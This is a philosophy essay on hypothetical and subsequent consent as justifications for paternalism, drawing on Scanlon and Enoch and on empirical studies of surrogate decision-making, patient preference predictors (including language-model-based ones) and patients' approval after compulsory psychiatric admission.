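The seat belt law helps a hundred people and harms two, but Scanlon's 1998 theory could take these numbers into account only to break a tie. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, he says it was a mistake to compare one person's reason only with the single strongest reason on the other side. He now holds that anyone who wants to reject a principle must consider everybody's reasons, and that these add up for her, much as a father's reasons to go home early add up if his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise.

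One of the two drivers whom the belt will kill wants to reject the law. Her reason to go on living and the other victim's balance the same reasons of two of the hundred drivers whom the belt will save. That leaves 98 people with equally serious reasons against her, so it would be unreasonable for her to reject the law. One of the hundred wants to reject a principle that lets the legislature leave belts optional. The other 99 cannot add their reasons to his, because a reason for rejecting a principle must be personal to the one who rejects it. But they weaken the case against his objection, since two of them balance the two whom the law would kill, and his own reason is then enough to reject the principle.

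Scanlon developed this argument for a case in which a rescuer in a boat must choose between people stranded on rocks by a rising tide. Unlike those people, the hundred drivers could have protected themselves by fastening their belts, even without a law. His new way of counting gives the two victims a good answer, but whether the hundred could complain if there were no law still depends on how much protection their own choice gave them.

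Scanlon acknowledges that his revision works neatly only when the harms are equal. To decide about the seat belts that prevent paralysed legs but kill two drivers, we would need to know how many cases of paralysed legs can balance a death, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. He also thinks that some reasons do not count at all in some decisions, as a stranger's momentary enjoyment does not count when another person is in great pain. He says that deciding which reasons count is, broadly speaking, a moral question. The ten hours a driver spends buckling her belt plainly bear on whether she should run her own risk of death, but it is less clear that a million drivers' hours bear on whether 98 other people should die.

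Scanlon also concedes that judgments about whether a reason is sufficient may be much less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain. This matters little for seat belts, where the reasons are about as clear as the conclusion. But for the rider who loves the wind on her scalp, we have to judge directly whether her reason is good enough, and the theory does not make that easier. Scanlon replies that his critics need some account of their own. If the rider says that it is her head and that this settles the matter, other riders who want the law's protection can fairly ask why it should settle the matter for them.

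## Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent and its limits, from 2005

When the rider says that it is her head, she is claiming the right to decide. Even if her friend convinced her that wearing a helmet fits her values better than hurrying does, she could still claim that right. Enoch thinks that arguments about hypothetical consent have confused the question of what fits a person's values with the question of who has the right to decide. In his view, what a person would agree to can bear on whether an interference fits her deepest values, but it can't give somebody else the right to decide for her. He developed this view partly in reply to Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract, and partly in reply to the objection that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to a justification.

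### The redundancy objection

A doctor gives blood to an unconscious woman and explains that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Why would she have agreed? Presumably she wants to go on living, fears death, and cares about people and projects that she would lose. But these already look like good enough reasons to give her the blood, and the doctor seems to gain nothing by adding that she would have said yes. Judith Jarvis Thomson made an objection of this kind in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), as did Thomas Hill in a 2001 essay on Kantian ethics. Enoch gives it a stricter form, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. For the transfusion it runs:

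1. The doctor may give the blood because the woman would consent if she were conscious.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the blood because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying what he does.

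The argument also threatens political uses of hypothetical consent. A citizen who would accept the state's authority if he were rational would accept it for some reason, perhaps that life without a state would be terrible. That reason justifies the state, and his agreement adds nothing to the justification. Husak had a similar suspicion about Gerald Dworkin's insurance policy and proposed asking directly whether an interference is reasonable.

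Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He compares consent with solubility. Any of several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a plant absorbs the substance only when it dissolves, the best explanation of the absorption is that the substance is soluble. Naming its particular structure would tell us less, because the other structures would have had the same effect. Philosophers call properties like solubility multiply realizable. They explain things even though something more basic always underlies them.

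Hypothetical consent might work in the same way. The woman might have agreed because she was afraid of dying, obeyed doctors blindly, enjoyed life, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all of these cases, but not where she would have refused, then what makes the difference is that she would have agreed. We already think of real consent this way, since a surgeon who has a patient's agreement does not usually need to know the reasons for it.

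Whether the reply succeeds depends on the imagined conditions. "If she had been conscious" adds nothing about what she ought to want, so we can ignore her reasons. The same is true of the traveller who would turn back if he knew that the bridge was unsafe. "If he had been rational" is harder to defend, because on most views a rational person responds to good reasons. Asking what such a person would accept therefore involves asking what reasons there are to accept it, and those reasons can justify the interference by themselves. Enoch allows an exception for a thinner idea of rationality, on which a rational person takes effective means to whatever he wants. He thinks Estlund's "normative consent" is especially vulnerable to this objection, since its conditions concern what a person ought to agree to.

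The rider's friend therefore has a stronger case if he predicts what she would agree to after reading the injury figures than if he predicts what a rational person would agree to, as Gerald Dworkin's insurance argument did. Even where the reply works, it shows only that hypothetical consent could matter.

### The test for going hypothetical

Enoch had earlier challenged philosophers who, like Railton, define a person's good by what she would want if she were better informed. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he asked what justifies the condition that she be better informed. We can make a watch more reliable by changing its battery because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why a theorist should improve those desires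 first. A theorist who does so seems to assume that there is a right answer independent of them.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information lets a person respond to an option as it really is. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but would love it if she tried it. Similarly, a tester who wants to know which ice cream someone likes best should have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure toothpaste has not spoiled the first one. Sobel also doubted that theorists had rigged the conditions to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch stood by his criticism in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

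Sobel seems right about ice cream. But his defence covers only idealizing that improves a person's grasp of her options, and it concerns what is good for her. Discovering that she would love pistachio doesn't give the tester any right to feed it to her.

Enoch turned his challenge into a test for hypothetical consent. We may appeal to imagined responses only if our motive for doing so fits our motive for caring about actual ones. Hypothetical water fails this test because people want water to quench their thirst. The case of colour is less clear. A theorist who says that things are red if they look red has to explain why a white wall under a red lamp isn't red, and may appeal instead to how things look to normal observers in good light. That is legitimate if her reasons for tying colour to appearances never depended on how things look to actual people on each occasion. To apply the test to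 consent, we have to ask why we want people's actual consent, and there may be more than one answer.

### Five patients

Enoch compares five patients who need a blood transfusion. A conscious Christian Scientist refuses it because of her religion. A conscious man refuses because he is terrified of needles. Two others are unconscious but would refuse if awake, one for each of these reasons. The fifth is also unconscious but would happily accept.

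Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the fifth patient and, more surprisingly, the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that treating the believer is morally worse than treating the frightened man, whether both are awake or both are unconscious.

The difference is hard to explain. Both unconscious patients would refuse the transfusion if they were awake, and we can suppose that both would accept it if they were rational, because he would lose his fear and she would lose her faith. Later approval does not distinguish them either, since both might be glad afterwards. If both would instead be upset to learn of the transfusion, hiding it from him seems much less bad than hiding it from her. Thomson had suggested that if doctors should not treat such a believer, the reason is that it would be bad for her to survive by a means she opposes. Enoch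 answers that the believer may agree that surviving would be good for her and still think that her religion forbids the treatment.

Enoch explains the difference by arguing that the believer's refusal reflects a deeper commitment than the frightened man's. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had drawn attention to desires about one's own desires. The believer wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it. The frightened man may wish to be rid of his fear, or at least not to act on it. Treating her, unlike treating him, is therefore "an assault on her very self". Enoch uses the term nonalienation for what is at stake for her, which is living by her own deep commitments.

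He does not conclude from this that doctors must let her die. In a 2009 essay, Arthur Kuflik had criticised Thomson by arguing that hypothetical consent may be morally relevant even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for anything. Enoch uses the example of boxing, where someone who thinks it wrong to punch a willing opponent will probably still think it less wrong than punching an unwilling one. Similarly, a doctor who saves the unconscious believer may have more to answer for than one who saves the frightened man, even if both did the right thing.

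The frightened man raises a difficulty that Enoch does not dwell on. This patient would refuse if he were awake, so what he would say then cannot justify treating him. Enoch needs conditions that bring out what a person identifies with and filter out what he disowns. The condition that survived the redundancy argument, "if he had been conscious", does not distinguish between these patients.

### Commitments or consent

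A critic can now object that the patients' deep commitments fully explain the doctor's reason for holding back, so hypothetical consent again adds nothing. Enoch replies that a Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim as the Christian Scientist, so the doctor's reason cannot be the content of either religion. The doctor may think that Christian Science gives nobody a reason to do anything, yet he holds back because the patient thinks it gives her one. This is true, but both believers have a deep commitment against transfusions, and the doctor can respect that commitment without asking what either of them would say. Enoch comes close to conceding the point. If commitment and consent really are rival explanations, he is "tempted to say" that he no longer cares which is correct, because a defender of hypothetical consent gets most of what she wants from either.

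Enoch also tries to separate the effects of commitments and hypothetical consent, using the case of a Christian Scientist whose faith is as serious as anyone's but whose will is weak. If this man is conscious and begs for blood when he sees that he may die, the doctors should plainly give it to him. If he is unconscious but would have given in had he been awake, his commitments count against the transfusion while his hypothetical consent supports it. Enoch admits that he is unsure of the right verdict here. He suggests that the case differs from those of a steadfast believer and a patient with no such faith, and infers that commitments and hypothetical consent must each count for something.

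This inference is shaky. One way to learn how deeply a person holds a belief is to see what he does when acting on it could kill him. If we know that this man would have given in, we may doubt that his faith was as serious as the example requires, and this doubt could explain why we hesitate. The example would then contain two kinds of evidence about his commitments, and his consent would play no independent role.

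Other examples further weaken the link between consent and commitment. One patient wants to live and would be content to receive blood, but believes that her religion forbids her to consent to it. She would never say yes, and it is unclear whether she would mind if nobody asked her. Enoch does not know what to say about her and sets such cases aside. Japa Pallikkathayil, in an unpublished paper, describes an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. If all that mattered was whether he would agree, you could take the book. Enoch suggests asking what the colleague's ideal adviser would want you to do, given that you have not consulted the colleague. The adviser might well want you to wait, because the colleague cares about being asked.

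### The salt at dinner

Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes withholds the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern and understands the risk, but sometimes he insists on having it. If she still refuses to pass it, she fails to respect his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments depends on a salty dinner. Enoch calls the value at stake sovereignty, which means having the last say on matters that are one's own to decide. Sovereignty requires her to respect the decision he actually made, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions.

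This gives Enoch two reasons why we want people's consent, and his test gives a different result for each. If we want consent so that people can live by their deep commitments, hypothetical consent can sometimes serve that purpose, since it helps us find out what fits those commitments. If we want it so that people have the final say, hypothetical consent is useless. The conscious man who fears needles can complain only that the doctor infringes his sovereignty, whereas the conscious believer can also complain that the doctor violates her deep commitments. Enoch thinks that once she is unconscious, her sovereignty no longer matters in the same way but her commitments still do.

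Sovereignty can also be respected when the other value is not. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tentatively describes a woman who believes deeply in sexual modesty but one evening wants to sleep with the man she is having a drink with, and takes the initiative. If they have sex, this may go against her commitments, but it does not infringe her sovereignty.

Sex is also where sovereignty matters most. If a woman has said no, having sex with her is impermissible even if she would have agreed in other circumstances, and even if she refused because of a passing mood or a fear she would like to be rid of. A transfusion also intrudes on someone's body, but Enoch points out that the doctor has a powerful and benevolent reason for it. For a transfusion, it may also be enough that the patient does not object, whereas sex may require a positive wish to take part. He allows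 that hypothetical consent may count for something where nobody has refused, as when someone wakes a partner of many years with a sexual touch.

### Competent people who refuse

Paternalism is hardest to defend when the person is awake, able to decide and saying no. Suppose the rider regards her impatience as a fault, as the frightened patient regards his fear of needles, and wants above all to see her children grow up. Her friend can fairly say that keeping the keys does not alienate her from anything she cares about. Enoch accepts that a paternalist may bring a weak-willed person's life closer to her deep commitments, but thinks that doing so violates her sovereignty. The friend therefore still has to answer her complaint about sovereignty.

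The novelist's brother may be unable to answer either of his sister's objections. If smoking at her desk is part of how she understands her life as a writer, throwing away her cigarettes violates a deep commitment as well as her explicit instruction. If it is only a habit she enjoys, he violates only her sovereignty. He can't tell which is true from the cigarettes in her desk, and if he asks her, she will only repeat her instruction to leave them there.

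Enoch does not say how sovereignty applies to the traveller at the unsafe bridge, who is also awake and trying to do what others prevent, but a case he takes from Railton may help. If a composer seems to have made a slip in her score, someone who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, because she never decided to write the slip. But if she is standing there and insists that it is not a mistake, nobody can change the score and claim to respect her sovereignty. Similarly, a rescuer who stops the traveller may respect his sovereignty, because he never decided to step onto rotten planks. A traveller who knows about the planks and still wants to cross is like the composer who insists, and so is a rider who has read the injury figures.

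Enoch thinks that sovereignty is so central in politics that theories which base the state's authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". Matching everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement, but a dictator whose rule matched them would still be a dictator, because the people he governed would have no say. A helmet law passed by an elected legislature is easier to defend, since riders can vote. But one vote among millions does not give a rider the last say over whether she wears a helmet. The legislature therefore cannot claim that the law leaves her autonomy untouched because she would want it on reflection, and would have to admit, as Berlin wanted, that it is overruling her.

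### Preferences shaped by injustice

An account that protects deep commitments must also cover people whose circumstances gave them bad ones. Enoch discusses a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. She grew up in a society that treats women unjustly, and she wholeheartedly approves of her sacrifice. By Frankfurt's standard, her commitment is as deep as the Christian Scientist's, so feeding her against her will would be just as much an assault on her self.

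Enoch now denies this, arguing that a preference lacks the value of nonalienation, even if the person endorses it, when injustice towards her shaped it in the appropriate way. A woman in a fairer society might go hungry for her husband out of love and be fully autonomous, so the problem is how the preference was formed rather than its content. An injustice can also lead to a preference without making it alienated. If kidnappers lock a man in a room with a piano and he comes to love playing it, that love is still his own. Enoch treats autonomy here as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how much it shaped the preference. He adds that a person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands where it came from.

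He calls the result a "dangerous conclusion". When an unjust upbringing has produced someone's choice, the usual reason to leave it alone, that she is living by her own commitments, weakens and may disappear. He adds that losing a reason against interfering does not create a reason to interfere. The woman may also be making the best of bad options, and taking away the one she chose would then only harm her further. Outsiders may find it very hard to tell these cases apart. And even if her choice is not autonomous in the sense of nonalienation, her sovereignty is still at stake. Enoch criticises Mill for treating the consent of women in Mormon polygamous marriages as if it settled whether the state could interfere, without asking what had shaped their wills, but he does not say that the state should have interfered.

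The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) associates autonomy with motives that a person takes as her own and that do not result from "manipulative or distorting external forces". Frankfurt's standard covers only the first part. Enoch's concern with injustice is one way to specify the second, and it helps with the case of the cult's daughter, whose approval of her upbringing Chwang found hard to discount. On Enoch's view, her approval counts for less if it resulted from a wrong her parents did to her.

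But this makes the protection of deep commitments depend on disputed judgments about justice. The Christian Scientist's parents may have kept her from learning any medicine. If that wronged her, a doctor who wants to give her blood can argue that her refusal is not fully her own, even though it was the clearest example of a deep commitment. On a demanding theory of justice, few preferences would escape such doubts. Enoch thinks this worry is about politics and perhaps the human condition, not his theory. Yet the more preferences it affects, the more people have to rely on sovereignty alone for protection.

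### How the two values weigh

Enoch does not say how to weigh nonalienation and sovereignty against each other or against a person's welfare. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) allows that other values may outweigh autonomy in particular cases, and perhaps even systematically. This explains why he could leave open whether doctors may treat the conscious man who fears needles. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, mentions the common view that a physician must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even if treatment would be decidedly better for the patient. That view is hard to apply to a man who refuses out of a fear he disowns, because his decision does not express what he cares about.

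Much depends on whether sovereignty matters in its own right. In 2017 Enoch left open the possibility that it matters only because people who have the last say usually end up living by their own commitments. If so, someone who knew those commitments better than the person herself could overrule her with little loss to her autonomy. The salt example suggests that sovereignty does matter in its own right, because the father has a complaint even though his daughter threatens none of his commitments. A defender of the derivative view could reply that the complaint comes from a habit of defending our authority everywhere because it is usually worth defending. That explanation seems inadequate for sex, where a refusal settles the matter even if it goes against everything else the person wants.

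Enoch's later work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any, ties the two values together. Suppose his daughter keeps the salt on the sideboard, where he seldom thinks of it. He can still have it whenever he asks, and he eats more as he would want to on reflection, so she violates neither sovereignty nor nonalienation. *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024) argues that such a nudge can still undermine autonomy, since the full value of autonomy requires that a person live by her commitments because she has the say. Here, he eats a healthier dinner because of where his daughter put the salt.

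If this is right, a paternalist gains less than he may think. The friend who keeps the rider's keys might claim to have traded some of her sovereignty for a life closer to her commitments. But such a life would be valuable partly because she brought it about by her own decisions, and he has taken one of those decisions away. He has still protected her from a head injury, and that may be enough to justify what he did.

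Sovereignty also probably does not fade as quickly as Enoch supposes when a person loses consciousness. He writes that if the man who fears needles suddenly passes out, the main problem with treating him "has just been solved". The doctor no longer has to hold him down, but the man refused treatment only a minute ago. If a neighbour refuses to lend me his car and then falls asleep, I still may not take it. The doctor may have a good enough reason to save the man's life anyway, but he would be acting against a refusal that the man never withdrew.

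A patient who arrives unconscious and was never asked has made no such refusal. Hypothetical consent has its best claim to matter in her case. The doctor has to judge what she is committed to and which of her fears she would disown, usually with only her relatives to help him.

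## Evidence from medicine on predicted and later consent, 2006–2026

When a patient cannot decide for herself and has not named anyone to decide for her, most American states tell doctors to turn to her family. Her relatives must make the decision she would have made, even if they would prefer a different one or think another would be better for her. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that it combines a factual question, what she would have decided in these circumstances if she could, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer.

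Few philosophers deny that hypothetical consent can justify treatment when nobody can ask the patient and she has left no refusal. Even Ronald Dworkin accepted this for an unconscious man who is bleeding. It is harder to establish what the patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She wrote no advance directive, a document setting out which treatments a person would want if she could no longer say. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

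### How often relatives are right

To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers ask patients who are still competent about an imaginary case, such as whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if they were in a coma from which they were unlikely to wake. They separately ask each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for the patient, to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference.

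Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates who are right 68 per cent of the time may still know little about what the particular patient wants, because a surrogate who knows only what most people want will often be right too. A 2013 paper with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports a study in which 200 pairs were asked about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly in 96 per cent of cases. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for every patient would have been slightly more accurate.

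Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa. If *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate we would expect by chance, given how often each side says yes, then

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the stroke example, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in about 95.1 per cent of cases. Actual agreement was 0.9 percentage points higher, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of about 0.18. On the question of whether the patient would join one type of clinical trial, kappa fell to −0.02.

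Married couples do not seem to know each other's wishes much better. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners themselves said. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 per cent of answers were exactly right. Respondents did best on whether the partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery of capacity unlikely. But about 95 per cent of the sample would forgo it, so a stranger who gave that answer for everyone could again have done better. On whether the partner cared about choosing where to die, 42 per cent got even the general direction wrong.

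More than 80 per cent of these respondents thought that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who thought so were somewhat more accurate than the rest, but still made many mistakes. Yale Daily News' *Surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) reports a wider gap between confidence and accuracy in an American study by a team including Terri Fried. Three quarters of the surrogates were extremely confident that they could decide correctly, but only 21 per cent knew how the patient had rated all the states of health in the study.

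Discussing patients' preferences with their surrogates may improve the surrogates' accuracy more than the 2006 review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review by Meier and colleagues of studies about patients who might lose their mental capacity, found a median agreement of 71 per cent between surrogates and patients, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. In one of the studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Meier and colleagues also note that surrogates frequently project their own preferences onto the patient.

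These figures weaken one argument for letting the family decide, which is that relatives know what the patient would want. They don't show that someone else should decide, since a patient may want her husband to choose for her even if he chooses wrongly. The figures also come from hypothetical cases, because nobody can check what a patient in a coma wants. A frightened husband at the hospital may predict less accurately than he would on a questionnaire.

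### Predicting from people like the patient

A doctor could also predict a patient's wishes directly from what most people want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested this with a single rule drawn from American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she does not want it otherwise. On some scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both scores exceeded the surrogates' 68 per cent across those studies, probably because many of these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.

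The rule uses no information about the patient except her medical condition. In one of the surveys on which it is based, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Anyone who applies the rule to patients in such a coma will therefore be wrong about the remaining quarter, who may have strong religious or personal reasons for their view.

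In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler made a fuller proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. A large survey would record people's age, gender, religion, education and similar characteristics, along with their general values, relevant experiences and choices in imaginary medical cases. A statistical model would link characteristics to choices. A doctor would then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

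Shalowitz and colleagues had illustrated the idea with a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They supposed that 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, and considered three ways to use such a figure. The family could take it into account and still decide, doctors could follow it in place of the family, or people could say in an advance directive which of these they preferred.

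A person who expects to be typical has good reason to choose a tool that predicts a patient's wishes correctly nine times in ten over a cousin who is right two times in three. This is an ex ante argument, made before anyone knows whose wishes the tool will get wrong, but some people know more than others about their own risk. A member of a small religious community may already know that the tool is likely to be wrong about her, and she has a complaint if doctors consult it without asking her first.

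### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor to meet that complaint. Developers would take a language model already trained on general text and fine-tune it (train it further) on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she was well, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments, or play a game that made her trade one value against another. If she had done none of this, relatives could describe her after she lost capacity. Developers could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

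Besides the patient's treatment preference, Earp and colleagues want the system to predict how she would like others to decide, including how far she would want her family involved, as well as how certain she was of her preferences and how much they mattered to her. For S, the output might indicate, based on her own writing, that she would want the feeding to continue, although most women of her age and background would not. Language models can produce equally confident text whether or not the evidence is good, so the output would also need to include an estimate of its uncertainty. Without this, a husband might defer to a fluent answer based on a few old emails.

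Nobody can check such a prediction against what S wants now. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest testing the prediction system on other people. Researchers would ask competent people what they would choose in carefully described cases, withhold those answers from the system, and compare its predictions with those of relatives. They could also study people who are close to losing capacity, predicting their choices only from earlier data and comparing the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. However, the illness may have changed a patient who recovers, so her later answer may differ from the one she would have given before it.

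### The first tests

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor that learns from data. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably hold, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

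The best model predicted clearly better than the partners did, but its advantage over a stranger's guess was smaller. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same Swiss survey, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation. If the larger sample was similar, a stranger who guessed yes for everybody would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the best model improved on that by seven or eight percentage points. The model also predicted a single decision, made in reasonable health, about an event that most people can picture, whereas S's family has to decide about months or years of tube feeding.

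The personalized model in this test used survey answers, not a language model trained on a patient's own words. By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their system. They cite a study in which a language model, given interviews with people, predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, which they say is close to people's own consistency over two weeks. Such models have improved quickly, and critics' 2024 doubts about whether one could do the task now look less serious than doubts about the evidence of a patient's preferences. Many people have never thought about tube feeding, and their emails may contain nothing relevant to it.

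### Statistics and the patient's own reasons

Some critics would object even if the predictions were accurate. Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argued against the population predictor because they thought a decision made for a patient should rest on considerations she would have taken into account herself. She might have thought about her marriage, her faith or her dread of being a burden, but she would hardly have reasoned that most women with her education refuse tube feeding. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* likewise treats reliance on demographic correlations as a threat to autonomy, because they need not reflect the individual's own values.

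The reply is that a statistic can be evidence of what S would decide without being her reason for deciding it. If her husband remembers that she once said she would want to be fed, the doctors will take this seriously even if he doesn't know why she said it. Earp and colleagues complain that critics hold the predictor to a higher standard than the family, and they seem right. But her husband is reporting something S herself said, while the statistic is based on other people's choices. That difference matters if substituted judgment is supposed to carry out her decision and not just match it.

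A personalized predictor narrows the difference if it actually draws on the patient's words. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. A good overall score would not rule this out. If three quarters of people would refuse life support in a permanent coma, a system that ignored the individual could still be right three times in four by predicting refusal for everyone. The informative test is how well the personalized predictor predicts the choices of patients who disagree with the majority, since a population predictor is least accurate for them.

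Earp and colleagues add that a language model can produce reasons people can examine. They imagine one that cites a patient's email from 1990, written after a friend's father had a stroke, in which he said he would never want to live unable to communicate. The family can find the email and ask whether he still thought so thirty years later. This is useful even if the email had little influence on the system's prediction, because the family then has better evidence than the prediction itself.

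### Prediction and permission

A perfect predictor would show what the patient would choose, which is the factual half of substituted judgment, but it would not provide the patient's permission. Waldron's worry about losing control has less force in S's case than in the motorcyclist's, though, because S has refused nothing and somebody has to decide whether the feeding continues. A prediction can guide whoever has the authority to decide, but it doesn't determine who has that authority.

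Families and patients may disagree about how much say families should have. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Patients seem less attached to their families' role. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after hearing that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants.

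A patient can decide while she is well whether and how the predictor may be used. She might allow it to use her medical records but not her social media posts, say how much weight it should have against her husband's view, or refuse it altogether. This also answers the philosopher Jakob Mainz's objection that people may have strong preferences about how others work out what they want. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style went further and suggested using the predictor to draft an advance directive, which the patient could then correct. Once she had read and signed it, the doctors would have her prior consent and would no longer need a prediction on the points it covered. However, she might sign a plausible draft without much thought.

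Without such permission, using a predictor is hardest to defend when a patient has lost capacity but still expresses wishes. A man with dementia may push away a feeding tube that he would have accepted at sixty. Even an accurate prediction of what he would once have said does not settle whether a nurse may hold his hands. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask about such a patient's present attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

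### What patients say after compulsory admission

Psychiatric hospitals regularly admit people who explicitly refuse admission. The law is usually based on the assumption that acute illness stops these patients from seeing that they need care, so they should come to accept the admission as they recover. If they do, hospitals can appeal to the subsequent consent that Carter and Chwang defended as a justification for paternalism.

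Between 2003 and 2005, an international team of psychiatrists recruited compulsorily admitted patients in eleven European countries. One month and three months after admission, interviewers asked the patients to rate their admission on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The team counted any rating above 5 as approval. A linked English study asked the same question and followed its patients for a year.

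| Hospitals | Time since admission | Patients answering | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven European countries | 1 month | 1,732 | 55% |
| Eleven European countries | 3 months | 1,497 | 63% |
| England, 20 hospitals | 1 month | 371 | 45% |
| England, 20 hospitals | 3 months | 307 | 50% |
| England, 22 hospitals | 1 year | 396 | 40% |

At three months, more than a third of the European patients who answered did not approve. About 27 per cent chose a number below 5, and 11 per cent chose exactly 5, which was neutral. A psychiatrist who justified every admission by expected approval would be wrong about a large minority, and could not tell beforehand which patients belonged to it. In England, a smaller share approved after a year than after three months. Different people answered at each date, so this may not mean that anyone changed their mind, but it makes it harder to dismiss Husak's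 question about which moment should count.

The missing patients could change the result a great deal. The European team identified 4,651 eligible people and interviewed half of them, 2,326, in the first week. Of the others, 771 were too unwell, 728 had left or absconded, and 826 refused. By three months another 829 had dropped out or did not answer the question. About 940 patients approved, which is 63 per cent of those who answered but 40 per cent of those who had joined the study. If all the missing participants had approved, the share would be 76 per cent. If we also count the eligible people who never joined, it could be anywhere from 20 to 88 per cent. The English study lost a larger share, reaching 396 of 1,570 eligible people after a year. Patients who felt wronged by a hospital may be less willing to talk to its researchers, but nobody knows how many of the missing patients felt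 that way.

Some of those who approved may never have objected. In Norway, *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of compulsory patients said soon after arriving that they wanted to be in hospital. If the same was true across Europe, and all these patients still approved at three months, they would account for 33 of the 63 percentage points. The other 30 points would come from the 67 per cent who had not wanted admission, so only about 45 per cent of that group would have come to approve. This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different studies. But the theory of subsequent consent depends on approval among patients who really refused, and the usual figure overstates that approval if willing patients approve more often.

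Judging an admission right is also different from consenting to it or being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital care, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about the admission. A patient can accept that somebody had to act and still resent being physically restrained. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which uses data from the same European project, found approval among 58 per cent of patients who had received forced medication and 65 per cent of those who had not. The forced medication may not have caused the difference, but a patient's judgement of the admission clearly does not cover everything staff did to her afterwards.

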